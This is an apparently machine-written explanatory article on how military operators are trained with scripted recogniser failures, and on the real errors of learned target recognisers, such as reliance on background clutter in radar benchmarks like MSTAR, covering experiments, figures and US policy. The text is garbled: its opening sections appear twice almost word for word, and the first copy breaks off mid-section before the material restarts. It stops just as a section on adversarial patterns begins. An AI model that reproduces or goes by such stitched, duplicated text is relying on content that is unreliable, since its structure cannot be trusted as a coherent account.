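# Scripted failures in operator training and the real errors of learned target recognition

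## What is a scripted failure, and why do trainers use them?

A learned target recogniser is software that finds and classifies objects in sensor images. It learns to do this from many images in which people have marked and labelled the objects. The US Army, which calls the technology aided target recognition, wants it in combat vehicles and in headsets that lay graphics over a soldier's view. A human operator sees the output and acts on it or overrules it. No recogniser is always right, so operators need some preparation for its errors.

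Much of that preparation can happen in simulators, with invented errors. A scripted failure is a recogniser error that someone designs in advance and inserts into an exercise. For example, an instructor or experimenter might program the software to overlook one tank or put a mark on one house. A model's own error is one that a trained recogniser actually made on recorded or live input. Trained networks go wrong in ways that a scriptwriter may not think of. A network may have learned the background instead of the vehicle, the scene may be unlike anything in its training data, or someone may have placed a pattern on the vehicle that disrupts the network.

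### From sensor image to operator's decision

The input is an image from a daylight camera, thermal imager or other sensor, stored as a grid of numbers. A neural network turns that grid into a list of candidate boxes, each with a position, a size, a class label such as "tank" or "truck", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A further step typically merges boxes that overlap heavily and discards those that score below a threshold. The display draws the remaining boxes over the image, and the operator compares each box with what is inside it and decides whether to fire, look more closely or move on.

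People can easily read too much into the confidence score. The network produces the score just as it produces its other outputs, and it can assign 0.95 to a box around a shed it has mistaken for a target.

A miss is a target that is present but unmarked, and a false alarm is a mark on something that is not a target. A wrong label is a box around a real object that names the wrong class, such as a truck labelled as a tank. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, since the display marks more of the real targets and also more non-targets, such as sheds.

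### Ways of scripting a failure

In the simplest script, the same failure happens at the same point for every trainee. For example, the recogniser might overlook the second vehicle in a column at minute twelve. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) came close to this in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a study of 22 Army drone operators. They modified the Army's simulator for the Gray Eagle and Shadow aircraft so that every operator flew the same hour-long mission against the same threats. An invented "target identification system" reported enemy armoured personnel carriers and gave a grid location for each. The operator had to check the location and report whether a vehicle was there before the alert disappeared. The scenario was identical for everyone except that 10% of the detections were false for half the operators and 30% for the other half.

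Another method is to choose the errors at random. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), researchers at the Army's Soldier Center and their collaborators had soldiers in a virtual-reality headset guard an entry point. A figure in camouflage walked towards them while fifteen civilians wandered around the scene, and the soldiers had to shoot the figure or let it pass depending on the pattern on its uniform. In the aided blocks, a yellow box or a soft glow always marked the figure. Each civilian also had a one-in-three chance of being marked on each trial, so three or four of the roughly ten civilians in view had a false mark at any moment. This method sets the average number of errors but not which civilians are marked, so a marked civilian looked no more like a soldier than an unmarked one. The researchers also told participants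 in advance that the aid might highlight civilians and asked them to ignore those marks, which made the errors much easier to notice.

A designer who wants exact numbers can set a quota instead, fixing how many errors each session contains and then scattering them.

In the remaining method, which researchers call a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person watches the exercise and produces the "machine" output by hand. Unlike a timer, this person can delay the failure until the trainee is busiest. However, no two trainees get quite the same session, and the errors are those a person imagines a machine would make.

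### Unmarked tanks and marked houses

*Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) used the quota method, and its simple design makes it a good example of the whole approach. The Army's night-vision laboratory partly funded the experiment. Participants looked at still pictures of grassland with trees and buildings and clicked on every tank as quickly and accurately as they could. A simulated aid placed a small tank icon above the targets. The analysis included 140 people, of whom 83 were undergraduates and 57 were online workers. None were recruited as soldiers, because the researchers reasoned that the task needed no military skill.

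Each person worked with only one type of error. In the miss-prone group, some tanks had no icon. In the false-alarm group, every tank had an icon, but so did some houses. Participants used six supposedly different aids in turn, with reliability from 25% to 100%. Each aid covered nine scenes containing a total of 36 "targets".

| Reliability | Correctly marked tanks | Errors (unmarked tanks in one group, marked houses in the other) |
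| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 9 | 27 |
| 40% | 14 | 22 |
| 55% | 20 | 16 |
| 70% | 25 | 11 |
| 85% | 30 | 6 |
| 100% | 36 | 0 |

(The paper prints 27 errors for the 40% aid, but 14 and 27 do not add up to 36, so 22 is almost certainly what the authors meant.)

Before the measured trials, everyone practised with a perfect aid and then with a 25% one. Monfort and colleagues wanted participants to experience the full range. In earlier research, trust had fallen sharply the first time an operator met a major failure, and they wanted that first fall to be the same for everybody. Participants next searched nine scenes without an aid to set a personal baseline, then worked through the six aids. The researchers told them to "reset their trust" after each one.

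The aid's misses never pushed people below their unaided performance, even at 25% reliability. People searched for longer and found the unmarked tanks themselves. But a fairly small number of false alarms, in which the aid marked houses, was enough to make people overlook more real tanks than they did with no aid. Compared with the miss-prone group, the false-alarm group was more than four times as likely to miss a target and twice as likely to click on something that was not one. Distance made both problems worse. As false alarms increased, this group also spent less time on each scene, which Monfort and colleagues interpreted as giving up.

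The two groups reported similar levels of trust throughout, so the people whose performance suffered most gave little sign of knowing it.

I would be cautious about the size of the false-alarm effect, though.

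## What is a scripted failure, and why do trainers use them?

A learned target recogniser is software that finds and classifies objects in sensor images. It learns to do this from many images in which people have marked and labelled the objects. The US Army, which calls the technology aided target recognition, wants it in combat vehicles and in headsets that lay graphics over a soldier's view. A human operator sees the output and acts on it or overrules it. No recogniser is always right, so operators need some preparation for its errors.

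Much of that preparation can happen in simulators, using scripted failures, which are recogniser errors that someone designs in advance and inserts into an exercise. For example, an instructor or experimenter may program an exercise so that the software overlooks one tank or marks one house. A model's own error, by contrast, is one that a trained recogniser made on some input, recorded or live. Trained networks go wrong in ways that a scriptwriter may not think of. A network may have learned the background instead of the vehicle, the scene may be unlike anything in its training data, or someone may have placed a pattern on the vehicle that disrupts the network.

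### From sensor image to operator's decision

A neural network takes an image from a daylight camera, thermal imager or other sensor and produces a list of candidate boxes. Each box has a position and size, a class label such as "tank" or "truck", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The system then typically merges boxes that overlap heavily and discards those that score below a threshold. The display draws the remaining boxes over the image. The operator compares each box with the part of the image inside it and decides whether to fire, look more closely or move on.

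It is easy to read too much into the confidence score. The score is another output of the network, which can assign 0.95 to a shed it has mistaken for a target.

A miss is a target that the display leaves unmarked, and a false alarm is a mark on something that is not a target, such as a shed. A wrong label is a box around a real object that names the wrong class, such as a truck labelled as a tank. Lowering the threshold for marking an object reduces misses but adds false alarms.

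### Ways of scripting a failure

The simplest script is a fixed event, such as the recogniser missing the second vehicle in a column at minute twelve for every trainee. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, came close to this with 22 Army drone operators in the Army's simulator for the Gray Eagle and Shadow aircraft. They modified the simulator so that every operator flew the same hour-long mission against the same threats. An invented "target identification system" announced enemy armoured personnel carriers and gave a grid location for each. The operator had to check the location and report whether a vehicle was there before the alert disappeared. The scenario was the same for everyone, except that 10% of the detections were false for half the operators and 30% for the other half.

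Another method picks the errors at random. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), researchers at the Army's Soldier Center and their collaborators put soldiers in a virtual-reality headset and had them guard an entry point. A figure in camouflage walked towards them, and they had to shoot it or let it pass depending on the pattern on its uniform. Fifteen civilians wandered around the scene. In the aided blocks, the approaching figure was always marked with a yellow box or a soft glow. Each civilian had a one-in-three chance of being marked too, so three or four of the roughly ten civilians in view had a false mark at any moment. This method sets the average number of errors but not which civilians are marked, so a marked civilian looked no more like a soldier than an unmarked one did. The researchers also warned participants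 that the aid might highlight civilians and asked them to ignore those marks, which made the errors much easier to notice.

A designer who wants exact numbers can set a quota instead, fixing how many errors each session contains and then scattering them.

Trainers can also replace the program with a hidden person who watches the exercise and produces the "machine" output by hand. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study. The hidden person can hold the failure back until the trainee is busiest, which a timer cannot do. But no two trainees get quite the same session, and the errors are the ones a person imagines a machine would make.

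### Unmarked tanks and marked houses

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) used the quota method in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*. Their experiment is a good model of the whole approach because its design is simple. Participants looked at still pictures of grassland with trees and buildings and clicked on every tank as quickly and accurately as they could. A simulated aid placed a small tank icon above the targets. The analysis included 140 people, of whom 83 were undergraduates and 57 were online workers. The researchers did not seek out soldiers because they reasoned that the task needed no military experience.

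Each participant worked with only one type of error. In the miss-prone group, some tanks had no icon. In the false-alarm group, every tank had an icon, but so did some houses. Participants used six supposedly different aids in turn, with reliability ranging from 25% to 100%. Each aid covered nine scenes containing a total of 36 "targets".

| Reliability | Correctly marked tanks | Errors (unmarked tanks in one group, marked houses in the other) |
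| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 9 | 27 |
| 40% | 14 | 22 |
| 55% | 20 | 16 |
| 70% | 25 | 11 |
| 85% | 30 | 6 |
| 100% | 36 | 0 |

(The paper prints 27 errors for the 40% aid, but 14 and 27 do not add up to 36, so 22 is almost certainly what the authors meant.)

Before the measured trials, everyone practised with a perfect aid and then with a 25% one. Monfort and colleagues wanted participants to experience the full range. Earlier research had also found that trust fell sharply the first time an operator met a major failure, and they wanted that first fall to be the same for everybody. Participants next searched nine scenes without an aid, which gave a personal baseline. They then used the six aids in turn and were told to "reset their trust" after each.

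Misses by the aid never made people perform worse than they did unaided, even at 25% reliability, because people searched for longer and found the unmarked tanks themselves. But a fairly small number of false alarms, in which the aid marked houses as tanks, was enough to make people miss more real tanks than they did with no aid. People whose aid gave false alarms were more than four times as likely to miss a target as people whose aid missed tanks, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a target. The harm was greater at longer distances. As false alarms increased, these people also spent less time on each scene, which the researchers interpreted as giving up.

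The two groups reported similar levels of trust throughout, so the people whose performance suffered most gave little sign of knowing it.

The size of the false-alarm effect deserves some caution because "reliability" was defined differently for each group. For the miss-prone aid, it was the share of tanks that had an icon, while for the aid prone to false alarms, it was the share of icons that sat on a tank. Marked houses used up part of the second aid's quota of 36, so the number of real tanks fell with reliability, down to nine in the worst block. The Soldier Center researchers cite medical studies in which conspicuous computer marks led clinicians to stop searching early, especially when true targets were rare. Some of the apparent harm from false alarms may therefore come from having few tanks to find.

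For training, the more important feature is how the errors were chosen. Monfort and colleagues describe a quota for each block and random placement in the scene. They give no rule that ties an error to the look of a tank or a house, so it seems the errors were assigned by chance, regardless of the image. A tank half lost in the distance would then have had the same odds of keeping its icon as one in the foreground. Participants could learn how often the aid was wrong, but not where it was more likely to be wrong, such as near the tree line, because the design contained no such pattern. A trained network computes its errors from the image, including the background, so its errors can follow patterns of this kind.

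### Gunners and drone operators

An earlier Army experiment complicates the finding that false alarms are worse. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, had 24 students act as a tank gunner while also running a ground robot and answering questions over a voice channel. The aid signalled the direction of hostile targets through icons on a screen and a belt of vibrating pads. Both versions of it were 60% reliable, and the counts show how little that figure pins down:

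- The false-alarm-prone aid gave 10 correct alerts and 8 false ones, missed nothing, and stayed correctly silent twice: (10 + 2) / 20 = 60%.
- The miss-prone aid gave 2 correct alerts, missed 8 targets, raised no false alarms, and stayed correctly silent 10 times: (2 + 10) / 20 = 60%.

Which aid did more harm depended on the person. Students who rated themselves good at controlling their attention found more hostile targets with the miss-prone aid, apparently because they kept searching on their own. Those who rated themselves poor at it did better with the false-alarm-prone aid, because they followed its alerts and it never missed a target. The result is tentative, since only 12 people used each aid, but it is a reasonable warning against assuming that the error type that does more harm in one task will also do more harm in another. Monfort's participants had the whole scene in front of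 them, whereas a gunner has to turn the sight to look, so a cue about direction is more useful to the gunner even when it is often wrong.

Scripted errors can also fail to have the effect their designers intended. Wilson and colleagues hoped to produce two groups of drone operators with clearly different levels of trust, for use in later research on fatigue. The 70% aid made false detections at three times the rate of the 90% aid, but in an hour this was not enough to shift experienced operators' overall scores on either of two standard trust questionnaires. Operators with the better aid did agree more strongly with two individual statements, one about the system's consistency and one about believing it over themselves when uncertain. Because of the pandemic, the researchers got only 22 of the 34 operators they had planned for, so they could have missed a modest effect, though they had expected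 a large one.

### What a script gives the trainer

These are experiments rather than training courses, but scripts are useful to instructors for the same reasons. Every trainee can face the same event, so a difference in scores reflects the trainees rather than chance differences between sessions. Wilson and colleagues could attribute any difference between their groups to the aid because the threats repeated exactly.

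In a scripted scenario, trainers also know the right answer, which they need to calculate an error rate. With real sensor footage, someone has to establish what was in the field of view, and sometimes nobody can. In a simulator, the designer put the tank there. The Soldier Center experiment blended friendly and enemy camouflage in set proportions, so even a pattern with only 51% of one side's design had a correct label. Soldiers got half of those patterns wrong, compared with 6.6% of the pure ones.

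Trainers also script failures because natural errors can be too rare for practice. A recogniser that erred on one target in a hundred would need about 2,700 targets to produce the 27 errors that Monfort's worst aid produced in nine scenes. Few courses have time for that, and an instructor who waits for natural errors may finish the week without one. Packing errors into a short session has a drawback, though, because a trainee who meets one every minute knows to look for the next.

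A scripted aid is also convenient because it needs no trained network or labelled imagery. Wilson and colleagues built theirs from functions already in the Army's simulator, partly because restrictions on that software kept them from importing methods that earlier researchers had validated.

### What the rules require of operator training

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires the military services to certify that operators have been trained to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The services must also set up training, and review it periodically, so that operators and commanders understand how a system's autonomy works and what its limits are in realistic operational conditions, including possible adversary actions.

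These training duties apply to a recogniser that only points out targets. They cover both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and the directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it cues potential targets to an operator who decides which to select. Before the services field some autonomous weapons, three senior officials must also verify that adequate training exists and that operators and commanders use it. Purely semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review.

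The directive defines failure broadly, as any actual or perceived loss of intended functionality or inability to perform as intended, but it does not list which failures an operator should practise. The possible causes it names include malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A network that marks a shed as a target because of the grass around it fits the definition, but none of the listed causes describes it well, since the code contains no mistake, no enemy has interfered, and the situation may be ordinary. A service could train its operators entirely on scripted jamming and decoys and make a fair case that it had complied.

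The text may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a revision of the procedures under the directive. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense about the risks of a rapid update and asked what safeguards would accompany any version that shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing for a limited update to the definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

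The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, and would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the repository is created and trainers can access it, they would have a stock of real, rather than invented, errors.

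### Calls to train for AI error

People in military training have begun to ask that troops learn more than how to use the controls. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that leaders must prepare their units for AI output that is missing, manipulated or wrong, much as units practise with map and compass in case GPS degrades. Hay wants the Army to include AI in rotations at its combat training centres and in other realistic exercises, and to run controlled experiments there on stress, fatigue and how the software presents its results. Hay's reason is that nobody yet knows how far soldiers under combat stress will defer to a machine.

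The comparison with GPS fits missing output better than incorrect output. A soldier can usually see when a GPS receiver has lost its signal, and switches to the map. But if the recognition system draws a box around the wrong object, the display gives no such sign, and the soldier has to notice the error before starting any fallback drill.

*Training Trust* (2026), a session at ITEC, a military training conference held in April, came closer to this difficulty. Its published summary recommends that training environments simulate "epistemic conditions" as well as procedural tasks, meaning that trainees should practise not knowing whether the AI is right. It also favours interaction with changing AI behaviour over static explanation. The four-bullet summary doesn't specify where that behaviour should come from; an instructor could write it, or a trained recogniser could supply it.

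The choice between scripted failures and a real network's failures matters if the two produce different errors. An operator who has learned to catch unmarked tanks and icons on houses may have learned to keep searching when the display is empty, or to check a box before believing it. Whether that prepares the operator for the errors of a real network depends on how the network fails as well as on what the operator has learned.

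## Why do learned recognisers rely on the background instead of the vehicle?

During training, a network computes a score for each class from an image. A formula called the loss measures how far those scores are from the correct label, and the training program adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, repeating this for many thousands of images. The loss depends only on the scores and the label, not on which pixels produced the scores. If the ground around a vehicle predicts its class, training strengthens the network's response to the ground just as it strengthens the response to the vehicle.

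Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) give a simple example in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*. Suppose a network trains on a hundred photographs of a tank parked on gravel and a hundred of a truck parked in a meadow. The rule "gravel means tank" fits the photographs as well as any rule about turrets and tracks, so the network is likely to call any vehicle on gravel a tank. Gravel is a shortcut feature, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the object, and so fails when conditions change.

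The background can be an easier cue than the vehicle. It usually fills most of the image and its texture repeats, whereas a vehicle looks different from each angle. An ordinary test won't expose the problem, because developers usually test on images held back from the same collection. If the tanks were on gravel in the training images, they are on gravel in the test images too.

### Radar images and the MSTAR benchmark

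The most direct evidence on military vehicles comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An aircraft sends out radar pulses, and a computer combines the echoes from many points along the flight path to make an image as sharp as one from a much longer antenna. Each pixel's brightness shows how strongly that spot reflected the pulses. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where it blocked the beam, and the ground around it appears as speckled clutter. SAR works at night and through cloud, but the images are hard to read. According to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), only a well-trained and experienced eye can pick out the subtle differences between them.

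*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides target recognition into detection, which finds possible targets in a large scene, and classification, which identifies their type. Most of the experiments below concern classification, in which the network receives a small image, or chip, known to contain a vehicle and predicts the vehicle's type.

MSTAR has been the standard test for about three decades. It is a set of chips that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA produced in the 1990s, and it covers ten vehicle types, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Networks usually train on images taken at a depression angle (how steeply the radar points down) of 17° and are tested on images taken at 15°. They now score about 99%. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate that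 more than half of the studies in this field still rely on MSTAR.

Learned recognisers rely on the background because of how the vehicles were parked. Peng and colleagues report that all the images of one vehicle type often share the same background. Liu and colleagues add that most of the public images come from a single location. Even there, two patches of a flat field can look different in radar images, because radar echoes vary with the height, density and water content of vegetation, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*. A network can therefore learn which patch goes with which vehicle.

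### Two decades of warnings

Researchers have known since the early 2000s that recognisers can rely on the background instead of the vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reviews the history. In 2004 and 2005, Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting background clutter that the training and test images shared, and they warned against extrapolating the scores to real conditions. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it got more than 40% of the labels right, compared with 10% for guessing. In the same year, Heiligers and Huizing examined a network with 97.6% accuracy using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an answer. They found that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types.

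In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2021), Belloni, Aouf and colleagues tested a network trained on whole images by blacking out parts of the test images. Hiding the vehicle cut accuracy from 98% to 27%. Hiding the background clutter but leaving the vehicle visible cut it to 33%. Some of the loss may have come from the black areas themselves, since the network had never trained on images with parts cut out.

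Li and colleagues wanted a figure for how much each region contributes. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The players here are the clutter (c), the target (t) and the shadow (s), and v is the network's score for the correct class when only the listed regions are visible and faint noise replaces the others. The clutter's contribution is

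φ(c) = ⅓[v(c) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(c,t) − v(t)] + ⅙[v(c,s) − v(s)] + ⅓[v(c,t,s) − v(t,s)]

The share credited to background clutter is the average gain from adding it, over every order in which the three regions could be added. Across eight networks, this share ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four of them it was larger than the vehicle's. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also had the largest clutter share, at 50% against 27% for the vehicle.

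Contrast is part of the explanation. Li and colleagues found that each vehicle type had a typical ratio of vehicle brightness to surrounding ground brightness, and that this ratio was similar in the training and test images. When they evened out the ratios between types, background clutter accounted for less of the networks' decisions, but the larger networks still used its texture.

### The network that learned the weather

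Many people know this problem from a story in which the US Army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. The network passes every test, then fails on new photographs. Someone notices that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather rather than the tanks.

The tank story is probably untrue. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 and finds no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and on whether the network had picked up on clouds, shadows or film development. The story most likely began with a question at a conference. In an email quoted in a comment on the blog post *machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending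 a talk in Los Angeles, in about the early 1960s, on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting there that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone ever confirmed this.

The work under discussion may have been Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall's early tank recogniser for aerial photographs. Their processing removed overall brightness from the photographs, and Kanal later recalled that the project worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

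The essay also argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Modern networks usually start from weights learned on huge, varied photo collections, and developers standardise brightness and randomly alter the training images, so a network would be unlikely to fail in exactly this way. That is a fair point about brightness, but it is less reassuring about texture, and military collections are rarely huge or varied. The essay recommends using real examples in place of the legend, and MSTAR, which includes tanks, is a good one.

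### What is left when the vehicle is gone?

Shaya tested whether newer data and newer networks have solved the problem. The newer data is ATRNet-STAR, which Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built to replace MSTAR. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle (cars, buses, trucks and a few special vehicles) and no military ones. A drone imaged them at four depression angles in city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare-soil scenes.

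Shaya's main network was ConvNeXt-Small, a modern design pretrained on photographs. Shaya trained separate copies on three kinds of image: whole chips, chips with a square around the vehicle set to zero, and chips with everything outside such a square set to zero. Each copy was tested on the kind of image it had trained on, so the black patches were familiar to it, unlike those in the experiment by Belloni and colleagues. The figures are averages over three training runs.

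| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Background hidden | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the network without the vehicle received only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground around the edge of the chip, yet it identified the missing vehicle correctly almost three times in four. On ATRNet-STAR, accuracy was 63.3%, about 25 times chance. The position of the blanked square revealed very little, since a network given only the outline of the mask scored 5.2%.

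These results show how much information about the class the background contains, but not how much of it a network uses when the vehicle is also visible. The vehicle alone was clearly enough for a high score. The ATRNet-STAR figure may also be somewhat inflated. The official split divides the images at random, and Shaya notes that images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. Some test images therefore probably showed the same vehicle on the same patch of ground as a training image.

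Testing networks in new scenes gives better evidence that they use the background. The networks were trained on the sandstone and bare-soil scenes, then tested on the city, factory and woodland scenes. With whole images, accuracy was 96.8% on held-back images from the training scenes and 22.8% in the new scenes. Hiding the background raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, with gains in all three. This would not have helped a network that ignored the background, so the background must have caused some of the errors.

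However, hiding the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. One reason may be that a lot of ground remained in view. The visible square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle's box only 45, so about two-thirds of the visible area was not vehicle. The new scenes also change how the vehicle itself looks. Liu and colleagues show that buildings and roadside trees can block the beam and weaken a vehicle's echo, while nearby trees in woodland add echoes of their own. The recognisers do rely on the background, but this probably accounts for only part of the loss.

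The accuracy figures also weight all mistakes equally, so confusing two makes of small car counts the same as calling a bus a truck. An operator would care far more about some mistakes than others. Nobody has published an equivalent scene-change test on a large set of military vehicles, so the 22.8% figure does not predict how a fielded system would perform.

Training a network on radar from the start does not seem to stop it relying on the background. SARATR-X is a radar foundation model, a general-purpose network that learned to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images before it was trained to name vehicles. With the vehicle removed, it beat ConvNeXt by about 6 points on MSTAR and 4 on ATRNet-STAR, although the two scored almost the same on whole images. In new scenes it scored 16.8%, or 26.1% with the background hidden. Shaya suggests that filling in radar images taught the model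 a lot about terrain texture, but did not test this. It is uncertain which network does better in new scenes, because SARATR-X came out slightly ahead in the results of Liu and colleagues. Neither result suggests that SARATR-X can cope with a change of scene.

Systems that must find vehicles as well as name them fail in a similar way. Liu and colleagues scored six detectors by mean average precision, which measures from 0 to 100% how well a detector finds objects and labels them correctly. The detector that did best in familiar scenes scored 95.5% there but only 20.4% in new scenes. The highest score any of the six reached in new scenes was 37.2%.

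### Unfamiliar angles and missing vehicles

A vehicle also looks different to a radar from a different height. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images from some depression angles and tested them at others, always with 230 training images per vehicle type, so that adding an angle never added data. What mattered most was the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle:

- With a 15° gap, accuracy averaged 57%.
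- With a 30° gap, it averaged 39%.
- With a 45° gap, it averaged 26%.

Networks trained at a single angle scored 83–89% when tested at that angle. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help them at a new one. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, and splitting the training images between 30° and 60°, on either side of the test angle, gave 71.3%. Splitting them between 15° and 30° lowered accuracy to 63.9%, because half the images now came from 15°, which was little use for the test at 45°. More images at every angle might help, but Shaya did not test this.

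Viewing direction matters as well as height. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on vehicles seen from only one-sixth of all compass directions, the best of ten methods was right 29% of the time on views from the other directions.

More strangely, adding training images of most vehicles from a second angle made the network worse at recognising the rest from that angle. In practice, an armed force will have images of most vehicles from most angles, with some gaps. Shaya imitated this by training the network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and of 10 other types at 15° only, then testing it on those 10 types at 60°. When no type had training images at 60°, accuracy was 22.4%. When the other 30 types had them, accuracy on the 10 types fell to 9.0%.

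The network labelled 89.5% of the images of missing vehicles as one of the 30 library types, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. Shaya's explanation is that the network used the look of a steep angle as a shortcut, because every training image with that look belonged to one of the 30 types. The effect was smaller when the gap was smaller. Accuracy fell from 41.0% to 28.7% at 30°, but only from 71.0% to 68.6% at 15°.

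The network did fairly well on the 30 library types at 60°, with 68.6% correct. An operator who saw mostly those vehicles would have good reason to think the system could handle steep angles. Shaya calls the wrong answers "confident", though the paper reports only the names the network chose and gives no confidence scores. The network also could not answer "unknown".

The sensor's angle is normally available to the system, so Shaya proposes a simple safeguard. The system would compare the current angle with the closest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle, and refer the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

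### Photographs and thermal images

Learned recognisers also rely on the background in ordinary pictures, not only in radar images, which show little of the shape and none of the colour that people use to recognise a vehicle. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, created synthetic images of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. Each type appeared in two settings during training and in the other two at test time. A network with ordinary training got 37.9% right, compared with 25% for guessing. For the worst combination of vehicle and setting, it got 9.5% right.

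This test was deliberately harsh, because the settings predicted the vehicle type during training and indicated the wrong type afterwards. Real footage would rarely be so consistently misleading. But the experiment weakens one of the reassurances in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, because heavier random alteration of the training images, which blended pictures together and shifted their colours, reduced accuracy to 11.8%.

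The evidence from thermal cameras is harder to interpret. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on Army infrared videos of four vehicles in a desert, filmed from 1 to 2.5 kilometres away. Its mean average precision was 99.6% at those distances and 37.7% at 3 kilometres, where it scored highest on the T-72 tank (62.2%) and lowest on the pickup truck (16.3%). The extra half kilometre changes the background clutter, but it also makes the vehicles smaller and blurrier, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. The 99.6% probably also overstates the detector's performance, since the training and test frames from 1 to 2.5 kilometres seem to come from the same minute-long videos.

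### What does swapping backgrounds repair?

If recognisers rely on the background because certain backgrounds usually appear with certain classes, one remedy is to vary the pairings. Roder and Schweighofer trained a small network to separate vehicles from their surroundings, using a few hundred roughly marked images. They used a second program to fill the hole each vehicle left, then placed the vehicles on randomly chosen backgrounds. A network trained on these composites could no longer lower its loss by learning the setting. Accuracy on the synthetic vehicles rose from 37.9% to 95.3%, and accuracy on the worst combination of vehicle and background rose from 9.5% to 87.2%.

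Peng and colleagues did something similar for radar. They first replaced the ground in MSTAR test images with real ground from elsewhere in the same collection. Six networks lost between 48 and 73 percentage points of accuracy, although the vehicles had not changed. The researchers then trained the networks on each image alongside a copy with blank or random surroundings, and penalised any difference between the network's internal responses to the two. After this training, the same change of ground reduced accuracy by at most 4.8 points. Accuracy on the original test images fell by at most 1.3 points.

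The repair is impressive, but some weaknesses remained. When Peng and colleagues made the ground 3 decibels brighter relative to the vehicle, three of the repaired networks still lost 17 to 22 points. Wet ground or taller grass might cause such a shift. The replacement ground also came from the same sensor as the training images, so the test did not cover a different radar. Peng and colleagues also worry that a network focused more tightly on the target could be more vulnerable to interference with the target itself, including patterns computed to fool the network.

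Swapping backgrounds also doesn't change the vehicle's own appearance. A composite image can put a truck in front of trees, but it won't usually show a truck half hidden by them or seen from a steeper angle. Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge that their method ignores whether a vehicle fits its new surroundings. Liu and colleagues tested ten methods, including HDANet, a network whose training involved separating the vehicle from its surroundings. HDANet did best in new scenes but got only 33.6% right.

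### What an operator would see

A recogniser trained on images of open, dry country may work well there for weeks, then misname many vehicles when its unit moves to the edge of an industrial town. The display looks the same as before, with a box around each vehicle, a class name and a score. The errors appear together because every image contains the new ground. If that ground resembles the training background of one vehicle type, several different vehicles may all get that type's name. The false marks on houses that Monfort and colleagues scattered through their scenes had no such common cause.

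A confidence score may give the operator little warning that a label is wrong. Peng and colleagues found that clutter accounts for roughly a third of a network's confidence in its answer, so familiar-looking ground could raise the score of a wrong label. With a daylight camera, the operator can at least compare the label with the vehicle. With radar, few operators could tell one truck from another by eye, so they would have to decide whether to trust the label. Their best clue might be knowing that the unit has moved, which the display doesn't show.

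## What do adversarial patterns do to a target detector in the real world?

A change of scene can make a recogniser fail, but an opponent can also cause the failure deliberately with an adversarial pattern. This is a printed or painted pattern computed to make a recogniser fail while people can still recognise the object.

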